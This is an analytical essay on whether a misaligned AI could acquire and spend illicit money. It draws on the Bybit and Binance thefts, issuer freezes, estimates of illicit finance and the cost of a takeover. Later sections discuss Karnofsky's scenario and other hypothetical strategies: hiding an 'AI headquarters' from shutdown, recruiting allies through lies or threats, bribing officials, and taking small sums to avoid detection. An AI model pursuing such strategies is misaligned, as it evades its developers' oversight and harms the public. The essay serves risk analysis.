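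The share of the money that had "gone dark" fell in March before it rose. Either analysts picked up trails they had lost or Zhou changed how he counted. In both cases, "gone dark" describes what analysts can see at the time, and money can come back into view years later if a tracing firm improves its methods or a middleman confesses. The frozen share is more informative, because it rose only from about 3 per cent to about 4 per cent in seven weeks despite the efforts of the FBI and several tracing firms and a bounty of up to $140 million.

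### What the thieves could spend

After the freezes, the thieves still nominally held about $1.4 billion, but they could not have bought missile parts worth that much with it that spring. Hardly any supplier of missile parts accepts ether from a wallet whose address the FBI has published, so the thieves first had to find people who would exchange it for ordinary money.

The best available estimate is from Elliptic, which calculates that the thieves laundered more than $1 billion of the Bybit money, or around 70 per cent, within six months. Middlemen who handle notorious money expect a cut, and nobody outside the business knows how large it was here. If they took a fifth, North Korea would have kept about $800 million from this one theft, roughly what the Treasury thinks North Korea's thousands of remote workers brought in during the whole of 2024.

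A government can wait six months more easily than a burglar can. An AI system might also be able to wait that long, unless it expected its developer to shut it down or retrain it first. But North Korea already had its network of people to move the money, whereas an AI system would have to persuade strangers to handle stolen money for a client they could never meet. Human thieves also have to find people willing to handle stolen money, and some succeed.

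The FBI took five days to name the culprit, but identifying an AI system may also take longer. Investigators knew these hackers from earlier thefts and recognised their habits. An AI system stealing for the first time would have no record to compare, so investigators might trace the coins without learning that no human was behind the theft.

### Binance and the power to freeze

The theft from Binance on 29 October 2026 was about four times as large as the one from Bybit, and roughly equal to the total Elliptic had attributed to North Korean thieves in all previous years. *Binance hack recovery* (The Korea Daily, 2026) reports that the hackers got in through an engineer's laptop and the exchange's system for approving transactions. They emptied wallets on ten blockchains, most of them in about 20 minutes.

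This time much of the money was in stablecoins. Tether and Circle issue the two largest dollar stablecoins. *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (Novaknown, 2026), drawing on TRM Labs, reports that Tether froze $971 million of its tokens 37 minutes after the main sweep and that Circle froze $823 million three minutes later. By 1 November Tether's total had passed $1.5 billion, according to *How Circle and Tether Froze Billions From the Binance Hack* (Chowdhary, 2026). The hackers still had more than 420,000 ether and 18,270 bitcoin, worth about $2.4 billion. Neither currency has an issuer that could freeze it.

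The FBI and the Secret Service blamed TraderTraitor again that weekend. They published a list of addresses and asked exchanges, tracing firms and even the operators of the computers that run the networks to block them, as Radcliffe describes in *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*. Greig's *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026) reports that the hackers spent days moving the funds in thousands of transactions that appeared to be automated. An Abu Dhabi court has since granted Binance a worldwide freezing order for $6.5 billion, according to DL News' *Binance obtains $6.5 billion freezing order for stolen crypto*. The hackers will presumably ignore the order, but it gives exchanges and issuers a legal reason to hold any stolen funds that reach them.

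By 23 November the US government had helped freeze, seize or return over $2.9 billion, according to the Justice Department's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026). Prosecutors also started forfeiture proceedings for more than $1.1 billion in cryptocurrency.

| | Bybit, February 2025 | Binance, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount stolen | About $1.5 billion | About $6.36 billion |
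| What it was in | Nearly all ether | A mixture, with well over $2 billion in stablecoins |
| Frozen, seized or returned | About 4% after two months | About 46% after 25 days |
| Still out of reach at that point | About $1.4 billion | Up to $3.5 billion |

The authorities stopped a much larger share of the money than in the Bybit theft, probably mainly because of what the hackers happened to find in the wallets. Better enforcement may explain some of the difference, since the Secret Service says it identified and froze funds within minutes. Even so, the amount left over was more than twice as large as the whole Bybit theft.

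Victims get money back much more slowly than issuers freeze it. On 2 December, five weeks after the theft, BitGo moved 27.8 million tokens of USD1, a stablecoin it issues, from a frozen wallet to Binance. The Korea Daily calls this the first recovery. USD1's code lets BitGo transfer frozen tokens without the holder's consent. For an AI system, a forced transfer is worse than a freeze because the system could permanently lose the tokens while still holding the key.

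Binance thinks crypto controls work well compared with those of banks. It estimates that 11 per cent of illicit cryptocurrency was recovered in 2025, which would still leave criminals with 89 per cent. It says this recovery rate is 55 times that for traditional assets, which implies a rate of about 0.2 per cent for the latter. Digital Today notes that others have questioned Binance's statistics, and the exchange has an interest in the comparison because it has often had to answer for criminal money.

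### When issuers choose to freeze

An issuer's power to freeze money is only useful if somebody tells the issuer to use it. In the spring of 2026, money hackers stole from Drift, a trading platform on the Solana blockchain, passed through Circle's stablecoin, and Circle did not stop it. Drift's customers complained that Circle had watched it happen. Fortune (2026) reports that Circle's chief executive, Jeremy Allaire, answered that a private company freezing money at its own discretion would face a "moral quandary", and that Circle acts only when the police or a court directs it to.

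Allaire has a point, because few people would want a company to be able to block their savings on a hunch. But under this policy, a freeze depends on a victim or an official noticing a problem first. Binance noticed within minutes that it had lost $6 billion. If an AI agent earned its stablecoins lawfully, though, nobody would have a reason to ask Circle to freeze them.

The GENIUS Act, which President Trump signed in July 2025, makes US stablecoin issuers subject to the Bank Secrecy Act. They must have the technical means to block or freeze tokens and must obey lawful orders to do so. Foreign issuers must also be able to comply with such orders if they want US platforms to offer their tokens. These requirements do not cover bitcoin or ether. The Act takes effect no later than 18 January 2027. Tether and Circle could already freeze tokens, so the law mainly prevents a competitor from attracting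 customers with a dollar token that it cannot freeze.

### The Tornado Cash sanctions

Tornado Cash shows what can happen when the authorities want to stop software that nobody runs. It is a mixer, a service that pools many people's deposits so that outsiders cannot easily match deposits to withdrawals. Some people use mixers for privacy, for example to stop an employer from seeing everything they buy. Tornado Cash's core programs are on the Ethereum blockchain, and no one could change them or switch them off once its developers had given up control.

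In August 2022 the Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, making it illegal for Americans to use the service. The Treasury alleged that criminals had used it to launder more than $7 billion since 2019, including $455 million stolen by North Korean hackers. Six users sued, with financial support from Coinbase.

The plaintiffs lost in the district court but won in the Fifth Circuit appeal court in November 2024 (*Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*). The sanctions law lets the government block the property of foreign people and organisations. The appeal court held that the unchangeable programs were not property, because nobody could own them or stop others from using them. The judges acknowledged that criminals' use of the software was a real problem, but they left it to Congress to update the law.

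The Treasury lifted the sanctions on 21 March 2025, a month after the Bybit theft, but the authorities could still pursue the people involved. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted one of the developers, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. The jury could not agree on charges of money laundering and sanctions violations.

The ruling doesn't directly protect an AI system's wallet. Coins are property, even if an unchangeable program is not, and someone can exclude others from them by keeping the key secret. But the case depended on a law written on the assumption that a person or organisation has an interest in whatever the government wants to block. If an AI system held coins that no human or company owned, lawyers could argue similarly over whose property the Treasury was blocking. The government would probably do better with civil forfeiture, which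 doesn't require an owner. To collect bitcoin, it would still need the key or the cooperation of whoever held the coins.

### What cryptocurrency buys directly

An AI system that can spend cryptocurrency directly on what it wants has less need to exchange it. North Korea wants missile parts and fuel, while a misaligned AI would probably want computing power and people to do jobs for it. Sellers of computing power and labor are somewhat more willing to accept cryptocurrency than sellers of missile parts.

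People can buy computing with cryptocurrency on a small scale. Some minor hosting firms accept it, and people rent out spare graphics chips for tokens on online markets. The large cloud companies mostly bill by card or invoice. Google announced in 2022 that it would let some cloud customers pay in cryptocurrency through Coinbase, but these were businesses that Google already knew. There seem to be no good figures on how many data centres take cryptocurrency. If someone tried to buy a whole data centre with $300 million in bitcoin, the seller's bank would probably ask where the bitcoin had come from.

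Some workers accept pay in cryptocurrency. Some payroll firms now offer freelancers stablecoins, which are popular in countries with high inflation. In a 2024 survey of blockchain industry workers by the investment firm Pantera Capital, 9.6 per cent of respondents received their salary in cryptocurrency, mostly stablecoins. The share in other industries is presumably much lower. An AI system could probably hire a thousand people this way, but it would have fewer candidates to choose from than an employer with a payroll account.

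Companies have also begun to build payment systems for AI agents. The best known is x402, which Coinbase released in May 2025. Its name refers to "402 Payment Required", a reply code that the designers of the web set aside in the 1990s and hardly anyone used. A purchase goes like this:

1. An AI agent requests something from a website, such as a page of weather data.
2. The website's server replies with the code 402, a price and an address to pay.
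3. The agent's software signs a stablecoin payment for that amount and repeats the request.
4. The server checks the payment and sends the data.

The agent does not need to open an account with the website or give its name, which is convenient for honest agents because a one-cent purchase does not justify filling in a form. Google has added the x402 standard to its own system for agent payments, and the internet company Cloudflare helped Coinbase set up a foundation to maintain it.

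These systems bring an AI agent closer to having money of its own than a corporate card does, but they are best suited to tiny purchases. Spending $5 million one cent at a time would take 500 million payments. The systems also run mostly on stablecoins, because sellers want the money they receive to hold its value. The currencies that AI agents can spend most freely are therefore the ones that an issuer is most likely to be able to freeze.

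### How far the two positions are right

*Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency* argues that such access could open serious new ways for AI to do harm. People who worry about this think of cryptocurrency as an account that nobody can deny to an AI. Sceptics reply that analysts watch large sums and that a holder must exchange them for ordinary money to buy much.

The Bybit theft supports the first view on holding money. Although the FBI, the exchanges and every tracing firm were working against them, the thieves kept 96 per cent of the money for at least two months without any legal right to it. A bank account holding $1.4 billion of stolen money would have been frozen within a day of the FBI's announcement. The sceptic's premise that authorities can find and freeze what an AI system obtains by deceit is only partly true here, because the authorities found most of the money but froze very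 little of it.

The sceptic's case is stronger on spending. A state with years of practice needed about six months and other people's help to launder $1 billion. An AI system without such helpers might have been unable to launder any of it in that time. The authorities also act faster than they used to, at least with stablecoins.

Both sides tend to argue about enormous thefts, which are poor guides to smaller sums. The victim of a $1 billion theft has a list of addresses and a strong motive to trace the money. An AI agent earning a few thousand dollars a month from odd jobs would have no victim pursuing it, and it could spend the money on rented computing without using an exchange. At that scale, cryptocurrency already comes close to being an account that nobody can refuse the agent. A developer that discovered its agent had such an income could ask the issuer to freeze the tokens, but it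 would first have to find the address. If the issuer were Circle, the developer would also have to persuade the police or a court to make the request.

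## How large illicit money is beside the world economy

The $1.5 billion stolen from Bybit is roughly a thousandth of one per cent of what the world produces in a year. Comparisons like this support the last premise of the sceptic's argument, that whatever the authorities miss is small compared with what states and large firms control. We can't check that premise properly because nobody knows how much illicit money there is. The best-known estimate of the total comes from a 2011 United Nations study, which people still quote although its figures are for 2009.

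### The United Nations estimate

*Estimating illicit financial flows resulting from drug trafficking* (Pietschmann and Walker, 2011), written for the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, puts the proceeds of crime in 2009 at $2.1 trillion, or 3.6 per cent of world output. It estimates that $1.6 trillion of this, or 2.7 per cent of world output, was available to launder through the financial system. Cross-border organised crime, such as drug trafficking, brought in about $870 billion of the proceeds.

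"Illicit financial flows" usually means money illegally earned, moved or used, but definitions vary, and including tax evasion can greatly increase the total. In the United States in 2000, criminal income was 2.3 per cent of national output without tax evasion and 8 per cent with it. The UN's estimate of criminal proceeds excludes tax evasion.

Pietschmann and Walker did not measure any of this money directly. They collected earlier estimates, sorted them into groups and averaged the groups:

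| Group of estimates | Criminal proceeds, share of world output | Laundered money, share of world output |
|---|---|---|
| Studies of six rich countries, scaled up to the world | 3.5% | 2.5% |
| Global estimates from ten sets of authors | 3.6% | 2.5% |
| A calculation by the Financial Action Task Force, with newer drug data | Not used | 2.4% |
| Raymond Baker's estimate of dirty money crossing borders | Not used | 3.6% |
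| Average | 3.6% | 2.7% |

In the late 1980s, the Task Force estimated drug sales in the United States and Europe at $124 billion a year and assumed that dealers laundered about $85 billion of that. It also assumed that drugs accounted for a quarter of all laundered money, so it multiplied the $85 billion by four and got $340 billion, which was 2 per cent of world output at the time. If drugs had accounted for half, the total would have been 1 per cent of world output.

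Pietschmann and Walker thought the different groups agreed surprisingly well. The agreement is less impressive because the estimates are not all independent. Pietschmann and Walker multiplied the average for the six rich countries, 2.5 per cent, by 1.4 because crime seems to make up a larger share of poorer economies. The 1.4 came from Baker, the founder of the campaign group Global Financial Integrity, whose own estimate is also in the table. Two of the four laundering figures are the estimates of proceeds multiplied by 70 per cent, an assumption that goes back to the Task Force.

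Baker's 3.6 per cent also covers something different from the other figures, because about two thirds of it is commercial money, mostly linked to tax evasion. Using his figure for criminal money alone, about 1.2 per cent, would lower the average for laundered money from 2.7 to just over 2 per cent.

### Ranges and criticism

The published ranges are 2.3 to 5.5 per cent of world output ($1.4 trillion to $3.2 trillion) for proceeds and 2.1 to 4 per cent for laundered money. The individual estimates behind them vary even more, from about 1 per cent to 9.5 per cent. Walker's own earlier estimate was the highest.

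The commonly quoted estimate that money laundering amounts to 2 to 5 per cent of the world economy comes from a 1998 speech by Michel Camdessus, then head of the International Monetary Fund. He called the range a probable consensus and said he could not guarantee its accuracy. No published calculation supports it. The UN's estimate falls inside the range, but the range is so wide that this is only weak evidence that either is right.

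The Financial Action Task Force tried to produce a more scientific estimate between 1996 and 2000 but failed for lack of data. Peter Reuter, an economist who worked on that attempt, later concluded that the available methods give no more than "an indicative order of magnitude". Pietschmann and Walker quote him and ask readers to treat their own figures with caution, but people who repeat the $2.1 trillion figure often omit this warning.

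An order-of-magnitude estimate may be enough for the sceptic's argument. Even at the top of the UN's range, about 94 per cent of world output is unrelated to crime.

### How little the authorities seize

Pietschmann and Walker also estimated that authorities seize about 0.2 per cent of laundered money. They divided $3.1 billion in seizures, which the US State Department had recorded in 38 of the 62 countries it looked at, by an estimated $1.6 trillion in laundered money. More than 80 per cent of the seizures were in North America. By comparison, authorities were seizing over 20 per cent of the world's illicit opiates and over 40 per cent of its cocaine.

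The 0.2 per cent seizure rate is uncertain because the seizures come from an incomplete list of countries and the total is itself a guess. But the rate stays below 1 per cent across the whole UN range. Binance's comparison between cryptocurrency and traditional assets also implied a rate of 0.2 per cent for traditional assets, so it may rely on this old figure.

Authorities can do much better when a victim complains quickly. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers complaints to its Internet Crime Complaint Center, describes a team that asks banks to freeze fraudulent transfers before the money moves on. In 2025 the team took up 3,900 cases involving $1.16 billion and froze $679 million, or 58 per cent. However, the frozen money equalled only about 3 per cent of all losses reported to the centre that year.

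### Newer figures

There is no recent global total to replace the UN's, but there are newer figures for particular kinds of crime.

Chainalysis, a firm that traces cryptocurrency, adds up the cryptocurrency received by addresses it has linked to criminals or to sanctioned people and organisations. Torpey's *Illicit Crypto Flows Climbed to $154 Billion in 2025* reports that this total was at least $154 billion in 2025, up from $57.2 billion in 2024. TRM Labs (2026) puts the 2025 total at $158 billion. Transparency International U.S. (2026) cites both firms and warns that no single estimate is precise.

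Most of this money went to sanctioned entities and is not criminal income in the usual sense. Asia Times puts their share at $104 billion, which leaves about $50 billion for everything else, including scams, thefts and drug sales. TRM Labs traces $72 billion to A7A5, a token tied to the Russian rouble, and another $39 billion to a related group of wallets. A Russian importer who buys machine parts with such a token may be evading sanctions, but most of the money pays for the parts. TRM Labs also attributes part of the rise to new sanctions and better identification of addresses.

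The totals also grow after publication, because Chainalysis keeps linking old addresses to criminals. In *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025), Chainalysis raised its total for 2023 to $46.1 billion, nearly twice the $24.2 billion it had published a year earlier.

Ransomware is software that locks a victim's computers until the victim pays. Chainalysis counted about $820 million in ransomware payments in 2025 and expects that total to rise to $900 million, according to The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*. The FBI recorded only $32 million in ransomware losses. Some victims who report an attack give no amount, and the FBI's figure normally leaves out lost business and repairs.

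Victims of all types of internet crime reported losses of $20.9 billion to the FBI in 2025, 26 per cent more than in 2024. CyberScoop notes that the total includes only losses that victims chose to report. The Consumer Federation of America estimates Americans' true losses at $148.2 billion, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). The federation seems to have multiplied the FBI's figures by about seven to account for unreported crimes.

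Estimates of scam income worldwide are even further apart. The United States Institute of Peace put the yearly income of organised scam syndicates, many of them in Southeast Asia, at about $64 billion in 2023. The Global Anti-Scam Alliance, which surveys the public, estimated in 2025 that victims of all kinds of scams had lost $442 billion in a year. Its previous estimate was over $1 trillion. Scammers' income probably did not fall by more than half in a year, so most of the drop between the two estimates may be due to the method.

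### The figures side by side

| Item | What it counts | Year | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| World output | Everything the world's economies produce | 2025 | About $117 trillion |
| Military spending | All countries | 2024 | About $2.7 trillion |
| Criminal proceeds (UN study) | Gross income from crime, without tax evasion | 2009 | $2.1 trillion |
| Largest firms | Revenue of Amazon or Walmart | 2025 | Just over $700 billion each |
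| Scams worldwide | Victims' losses, from a survey | 2025 | $442 billion |
| AI investment | Capital spending by Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta, much of it for AI | 2025 | About $400 billion |
| Illicit cryptocurrency | Receipts of known addresses, including sanctioned entities | 2025 | At least $154 billion |
| Online crime against Americans | Reported losses, scaled up | 2025 | $148 billion |
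| Scam syndicates | Takings of organised groups | 2023 | About $64 billion |
| Internet crime reported to the FBI | Victims' reported losses | 2025 | $20.9 billion |
| Ransomware | Payments that Chainalysis could trace | 2025 | $820 million |

The table's $154 billion in illicit cryptocurrency receipts equals about 0.13 per cent of world output, which is $117 trillion, and about a fifth of Amazon's revenue. The survey figure for scams equals 0.38 per cent of world output, the FBI's total 0.018 per cent and ransomware 0.0007 per cent.

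The UN figure needs more care because world output has doubled since 2009. Applying its 3.6 per cent to today's economy gives $4.2 trillion, well over what the world's armed forces spend. That assumes crime has grown as fast as the economy, which nobody has shown. But if the estimate is anywhere near right, the sceptic cannot say that total criminal income is small compared with the resources states command.

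### Flows, stocks and profits

No single criminal has the total used in any of these comparisons. The figures are flows, meaning money received over a year, and millions of offenders share them. To pay for a large project, an actor needs a stock, meaning money it holds and can spend. A street dealer who takes in $40,000 a year and spends it on rent and food adds $40,000 to the flow each year but never builds up a significant stock.

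The cocaine trade shows how much of a flow can disappear this way. Pietschmann and Walker put cocaine sales in 2009 at $85 billion. About $1 billion went to production, mostly to farmers in the Andes, leaving $84 billion in gross profit. They counted only what traffickers earned beyond ordinary living costs as available for laundering. This was 92 per cent of profit at the wholesale level but only 46 per cent among retail dealers, or about $53 billion in total. Shared equally among a million traffickers, that would have been $53,000 each, before paying for guards or bribes.

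Criminals can also move money they never own. Chinese-language laundering networks handled $16.1 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025 through nearly 1,800 wallets, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026). That is about $9 million per wallet, but most of it belonged to the networks' clients. Danske Bank's Estonian customers moved far more money than they kept at the branch.

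So the size of the criminal economy is a poor guide to what one misaligned AI could collect. World output similarly overstates the resources available to stop it, because billions of people share that output and have already committed most of it to food, housing and so on. No government could spend more than a small part of it on stopping an AI system.

### Beside one firm or one armed group

Illicit money is much larger relative to the budget of a single organisation. The $820 million in ransomware payments would employ 4,100 people, enough to staff a substantial company, for a year at $200,000 each.

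An income that is tiny beside world output can still help a group take over a country. In 2021, UN monitors estimated the Taliban's yearly income at between $300 million and $1.6 billion. That August the Taliban took control of Afghanistan, a country of about 40 million people. Money was only part of the reason they won, since they also had tens of thousands of fighters and the Americans were leaving. A year's ransomware payments fall within the same range as the Taliban's income, as do the proceeds of the Bybit theft.

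The sceptic's argument is stronger if the AI system would have to outspend the largest technology firms. Four of these firms invested $400 billion in 2025, nearly 500 times that year's ransomware payments. Whether the premise about size holds therefore depends mainly on what the system would have to buy.

### Whether AI could enlarge the total

In 2025 the FBI received 22,364 complaints that involved AI, with losses of $893 million, about 4 per cent of all reported losses. Victims may not know whether a scammer used AI, so AI's true share of losses could be higher. The average loss was about $40,000, nearly twice the average for all complaints. Criminals may use AI more in the kinds of fraud that already involve large sums, so the higher average doesn't show that AI made the scams more profitable.

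Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in November 2026 that AI-assisted cyberattacks had risen markedly since September, as attackers combined automated tools with cheap AI models. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, more than four times as many as in a whole month that spring. Many of them probably involved AI. The British agency said the attacks were faster and cheaper than before but not new in kind, and thought that good security practice would prevent nearly all of them.

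More attacks do not necessarily bring in more money. The Record reports that ransomware gangs claimed 50 per cent more attacks in 2025, but only 28 per cent of victims paid, a record low. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* reports that total payments fell by 8 per cent, though later revisions will probably reduce that fall to almost nothing. The median payment rose more than fourfold to nearly $60,000, so the gangs got more from the victims who did pay. AI can make it cheaper to break into a company's computers, but a company with good backups can still refuse to pay.

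Fraud seems a better prospect for AI, because much of the work is writing friendly messages to strangers for weeks. The scam compounds of Southeast Asia force trafficked people to do this. The FBI reports that Americans lost $7.2 billion in 2025 to fake cryptocurrency investments, the compounds' speciality. An AI agent could do the same work at lower cost and in any language. Total losses would still be limited, because scammers compete for the same people's savings.

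AI could matter more by concentrating illicit money than by increasing the total. A human gang has to split its income among recruiters, guards, writers and bosses, and it gets harder to manage as it grows. If copies of one AI system did most of these jobs and worked together, they could keep most of the income. If they took one per cent of the $442 billion that victims lose to scams each year, they would receive $4.4 billion, about three times the Bybit theft.

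### Whether growth would bring tighter controls

An AI system that took $4.4 billion a year from the public would attract attention, and governments might respond with stricter checks on payments. The record so far suggests they would act slowly. Losses reported to the FBI rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $20.9 billion in 2025, and in that time the United States exempted its own companies from reporting their owners.

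American authorities also have a new Scam Center Strike Force, which goes after the leaders of the compounds and the US internet services they depend on. In Operation Level Up, agents contact people who seem to be in the middle of a cryptocurrency scam. They reached 3,780 victims in 2025, of whom 78 per cent had not realised they were being scammed, and the FBI estimates that this saved them $226 million. The estimated savings equal only about 1 per cent of the losses reported that year.

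Governments react much faster to a single enormous theft than to many small ones, as they did when hackers took more than $6 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026. A misaligned AI that understood this would have good reason to take small amounts from many people in many countries. If it made $20 million a year from fraud, that would be about 0.1% of the losses reported to the FBI, far too little to make anyone change the rules.

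## How much money a takeover would need

Whether $20 million a year is a lot depends on what a misaligned AI would have to buy. In his 2022 essay for Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky suggests that it might not have to buy much. He doesn't put a price on the property it would need, but he writes that "a relatively modest amount of property safe from shutdown" could house a huge population of AI systems, which would then earn money, recruit people, develop weapons and break into computers around the world.

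### Karnofsky's scenario

Karnofsky assumes that AI able to do anything a person can do from a computer arrives around 2036, and that training it takes far more computing than running it. He puts training at 10^30 calculations and running one copy at 10^14 calculations a second. The computing that trained the system could therefore run it for

10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds,

or about 300 million years. Whoever trained the system could use the same computers to run about 300 million copies for a year, which is 6 per cent of the world's working-age population. He also assumes, for the sake of argument, that the copies want to overthrow humanity and work together to do it.

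The copies would start out on servers that their developer could switch off, so they would need somewhere safer, which he calls an "AI headquarters". Human allies would get it for them. The AI systems might win these allies over with lies, threats or honest promises of better treatment later, then give them inventions to sell and ask them to rent servers and buy land. Humans would officially own the land, so the authorities would have trouble noticing anything odd. The AI systems might also rent servers themselves by posing as a customer, since cloud companies rarely need to meet the people they serve.

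Karnofsky also considers a world in which people have been careful and run very few AI systems. He borrows the researcher Carl Shulman's description of this world: "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks." A single AI could hack into enough servers to make a few copies of itself, find a few allies and use its earnings to grow. From outside, this might look like people renting servers to trade on financial markets.

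In *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, a July 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Karnofsky, who had since joined Anthropic, guesses that many of the obstacles to takeover would come from getting AI systems at different companies to coordinate. He thinks humans would be in a great deal of trouble if nearly all of those systems wanted to take over, even for different reasons. But he also thinks people might be able to make takeover "really hard or basically impossible" while AI systems are still at roughly human level. He admits that "everyone's just making stuff up here", a caveat that applies to takeover scenarios in general.

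### Buying influence

Money buys political influence less reliably than people tend to think. Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York, spent more than $1 billion of his own money on a US presidential campaign that lasted just over three months. He dropped out in March 2020, having won only in American Samoa.

Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, is a closer parallel because he used other people's names. US prosecutors said he spent more than $100 million of his customers' money on political donations, some of it through two colleagues. He got meetings with many lawmakers and regulators, but none of them could help him when FTX collapsed in November 2022. He is now serving a 25-year sentence.

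An AI system might need only a few well-placed people, such as a security engineer at a data centre or an official who approves building permits. Paying them can be cheap. At Christina Chapman's pay of $4,900 a month, $1 billion a year would cover 17,000 people.

However much money an AI system had, people who turned down its bribes could still report it. Suppose it had to approach 100 people and each had a 5 per cent chance of telling the police. The chance that none of them did would be 0.95^100, or about 0.6 per cent. The system would do better to ask for things that seem innocent, as the North Koreans often do, but that would limit what it could ask for. Even people who accept a bribe may not stay loyal once the risk to them grows.

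### Renting computers

Computing power is the easiest of these things to price, because people rent AI chips by the hour. A year has 8,760 hours, so a yearly budget B at an hourly price p pays for

B ÷ (p × 8,760)

chips running constantly. At $2.50 an hour, one chip costs $21,900 a year, and $1 billion pays for about 45,700 of them.

Current rental prices vary widely between chips. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives 28 November prices of $2.95 for the H100, which Nvidia introduced in 2022, and $9.52 for the newer and faster B200. Prices for the same chip also differ. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October an index of completed H100 rentals was well below the typical advertised price.

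| Price | Dollars per hour | Chips that $1 billion rents for a year |
|---|---|---|
| H100, completed rentals, mid-October 2026 | 2.74 | 41,700 |
| H100, 28 November 2026 | 2.95 | 38,700 |
| H100, median advertised price, mid-October 2026 | 3.53 | 32,300 |
| B200, 28 November 2026 | 9.52 | 12,000 |

An H100 can do at most about 10^15 calculations a second at the precision AI models commonly use. By Karnofsky's figures, that is enough to run ten copies of the human-level system he describes, so 38,700 chips could run 387,000. But chips spend much of their time waiting for data, and at 40 per cent of their peak speed they could run about 155,000 copies, close to the number of people Google employed when he wrote the essay.

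That would be a formidable workforce, but far smaller than 300 million. Running all 300 million copies would take 30 million H100s even at peak speed, and would cost about $775 billion a year. Chips should be much cheaper by 2036, but even at a tenth of the price, the bill would be $78 billion a year. So the modest property in Karnofsky's scenario could house a headquarters, but most of the copies would have to stay on computers that other people were paying for, at least until the AI systems found ways to run on much less computing power.

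The leading developers already spend on this scale. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year. That would rent about 1.5 million H100s for a year at the November price, though Anthropic uses various chips and surely pays different prices. An AI system with $1 billion a year would have one fortieth of Anthropic's computing budget. But Anthropic spent only $433 million on computing in all of 2023, when it was already one of the leading developers.

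The AI system would also have to keep adding computing power to maintain its share of the world's total. The world's stock of AI computing power has been doubling about every seven months, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. At that rate, if the system kept the same 38,700 chips for two years, its share would fall to about a tenth of what it had been.

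A buyer with enough money may still be unable to get chips. In early 2026, providers had sold out of every type of chip rented on demand, and those who had chips would not give them up, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. The price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. The shortage may since have ended, because The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply in recent weeks. Sellers with unsold servers are likely to ask new customers fewer questions.

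Whoever owns the servers an AI system runs on can switch them off. The system could avoid this by buying its own chips, which cost tens of thousands of dollars each, according to Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026). At $30,000 each, $1 billion would buy about 33,000 chips. The system would also need a building, a power supply, and a person or company to own the chips.

### From $1 million to $1 billion

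A misaligned AI could build up to $1 billion from a smaller sum. Ten doublings would turn $1 million into $1.024 billion, because 2^10 is 1,024. How long that takes depends on the rate of growth.

| Growth in a year | Something that has grown at about this rate | Time from $1 million to $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | A diversified holding of shares, over the long run | 102 years |
| 66% | The Medallion trading fund, before fees | 14 years |
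| 100% | Very few large companies | 10 years |
| Fourfold | The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025 | 5 years |
| Ninefold | Anthropic's revenue in 2025 | 3 years |

The last two rows use figures from *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). Anthropic's annualized revenue grew from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025 and had reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July 2026. These figures are revenue, not savings, and the two companies paid for much of their growth with investors' money. An AI system that had to hide what it was would struggle to raise money this way. You and Bye also note that technology companies with more than $1 billion in revenue hardly ever double it in a year.

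Medallion, a fund run by Renaissance Technologies, is a better guide to the trading that Karnofsky has in mind. The firm uses computers to find small patterns in prices. The journalist Gregory Zuckerman calculated that the fund returned an average of 66 per cent a year before fees between 1988 and 2018. The firm has kept it to around $10 billion, because larger trades would move prices and wipe out the profit. So trading could in principle take an AI system past $1 billion. But Medallion is probably the most successful fund ever, and an AI system starting now would trade against firms that can rent models as good as itself.

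Half the money arrives in the last doubling, so an interruption near the end is very expensive. An AI system that had to stop after seven doublings would have $128 million. Several things could stop it:

- The market could be too small, or competitors could move in.
- Larger sums bring in auditors, tax inspectors and banks' compliance staff, who might ask who owned the business.
- The developer could replace the model.

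The last of these may matter most. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Karnofsky for 80,000 Hours, pointed out that a newer model could supersede an AI system before its plan had time to work, and the system wouldn't know whether the newer model shared its goals. Andon Labs replaced the model behind its café manager within about two months. A system that expects to be out of service next year can't carry out a ten-year plan. A copy that had escaped from its developer could keep running, but it would soon be competing with much better models.

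A venture could also fail. If it had a 30 per cent chance of collapsing during each doubling, only about 3 in 100 ventures would complete all ten. Those odds would be poor for a human founder, but an AI system running hundreds of small ventures at once might accept them, provided that one failure didn't reveal the others.

### Building industry and weapons

Factories and armies cost far more than rented chips. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts Anthropic's computing deals at $517 billion and OpenAI's at $750 billion. The Taiwanese company TSMC announced a factory for advanced chips in Arizona in May 2020, at a planned cost of $12 billion, and began large-scale production there only in late 2024. TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips, so a newcomer would probably have taken much longer.

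Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, finds that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of computing at the leading AI developers, so more money would not necessarily speed it up. If so, these developers must be waiting mainly for physical things such as chips, power connections and buildings. An AI system with a secret fortune would face the same delays and would not have a well-known name to help it get supplies.

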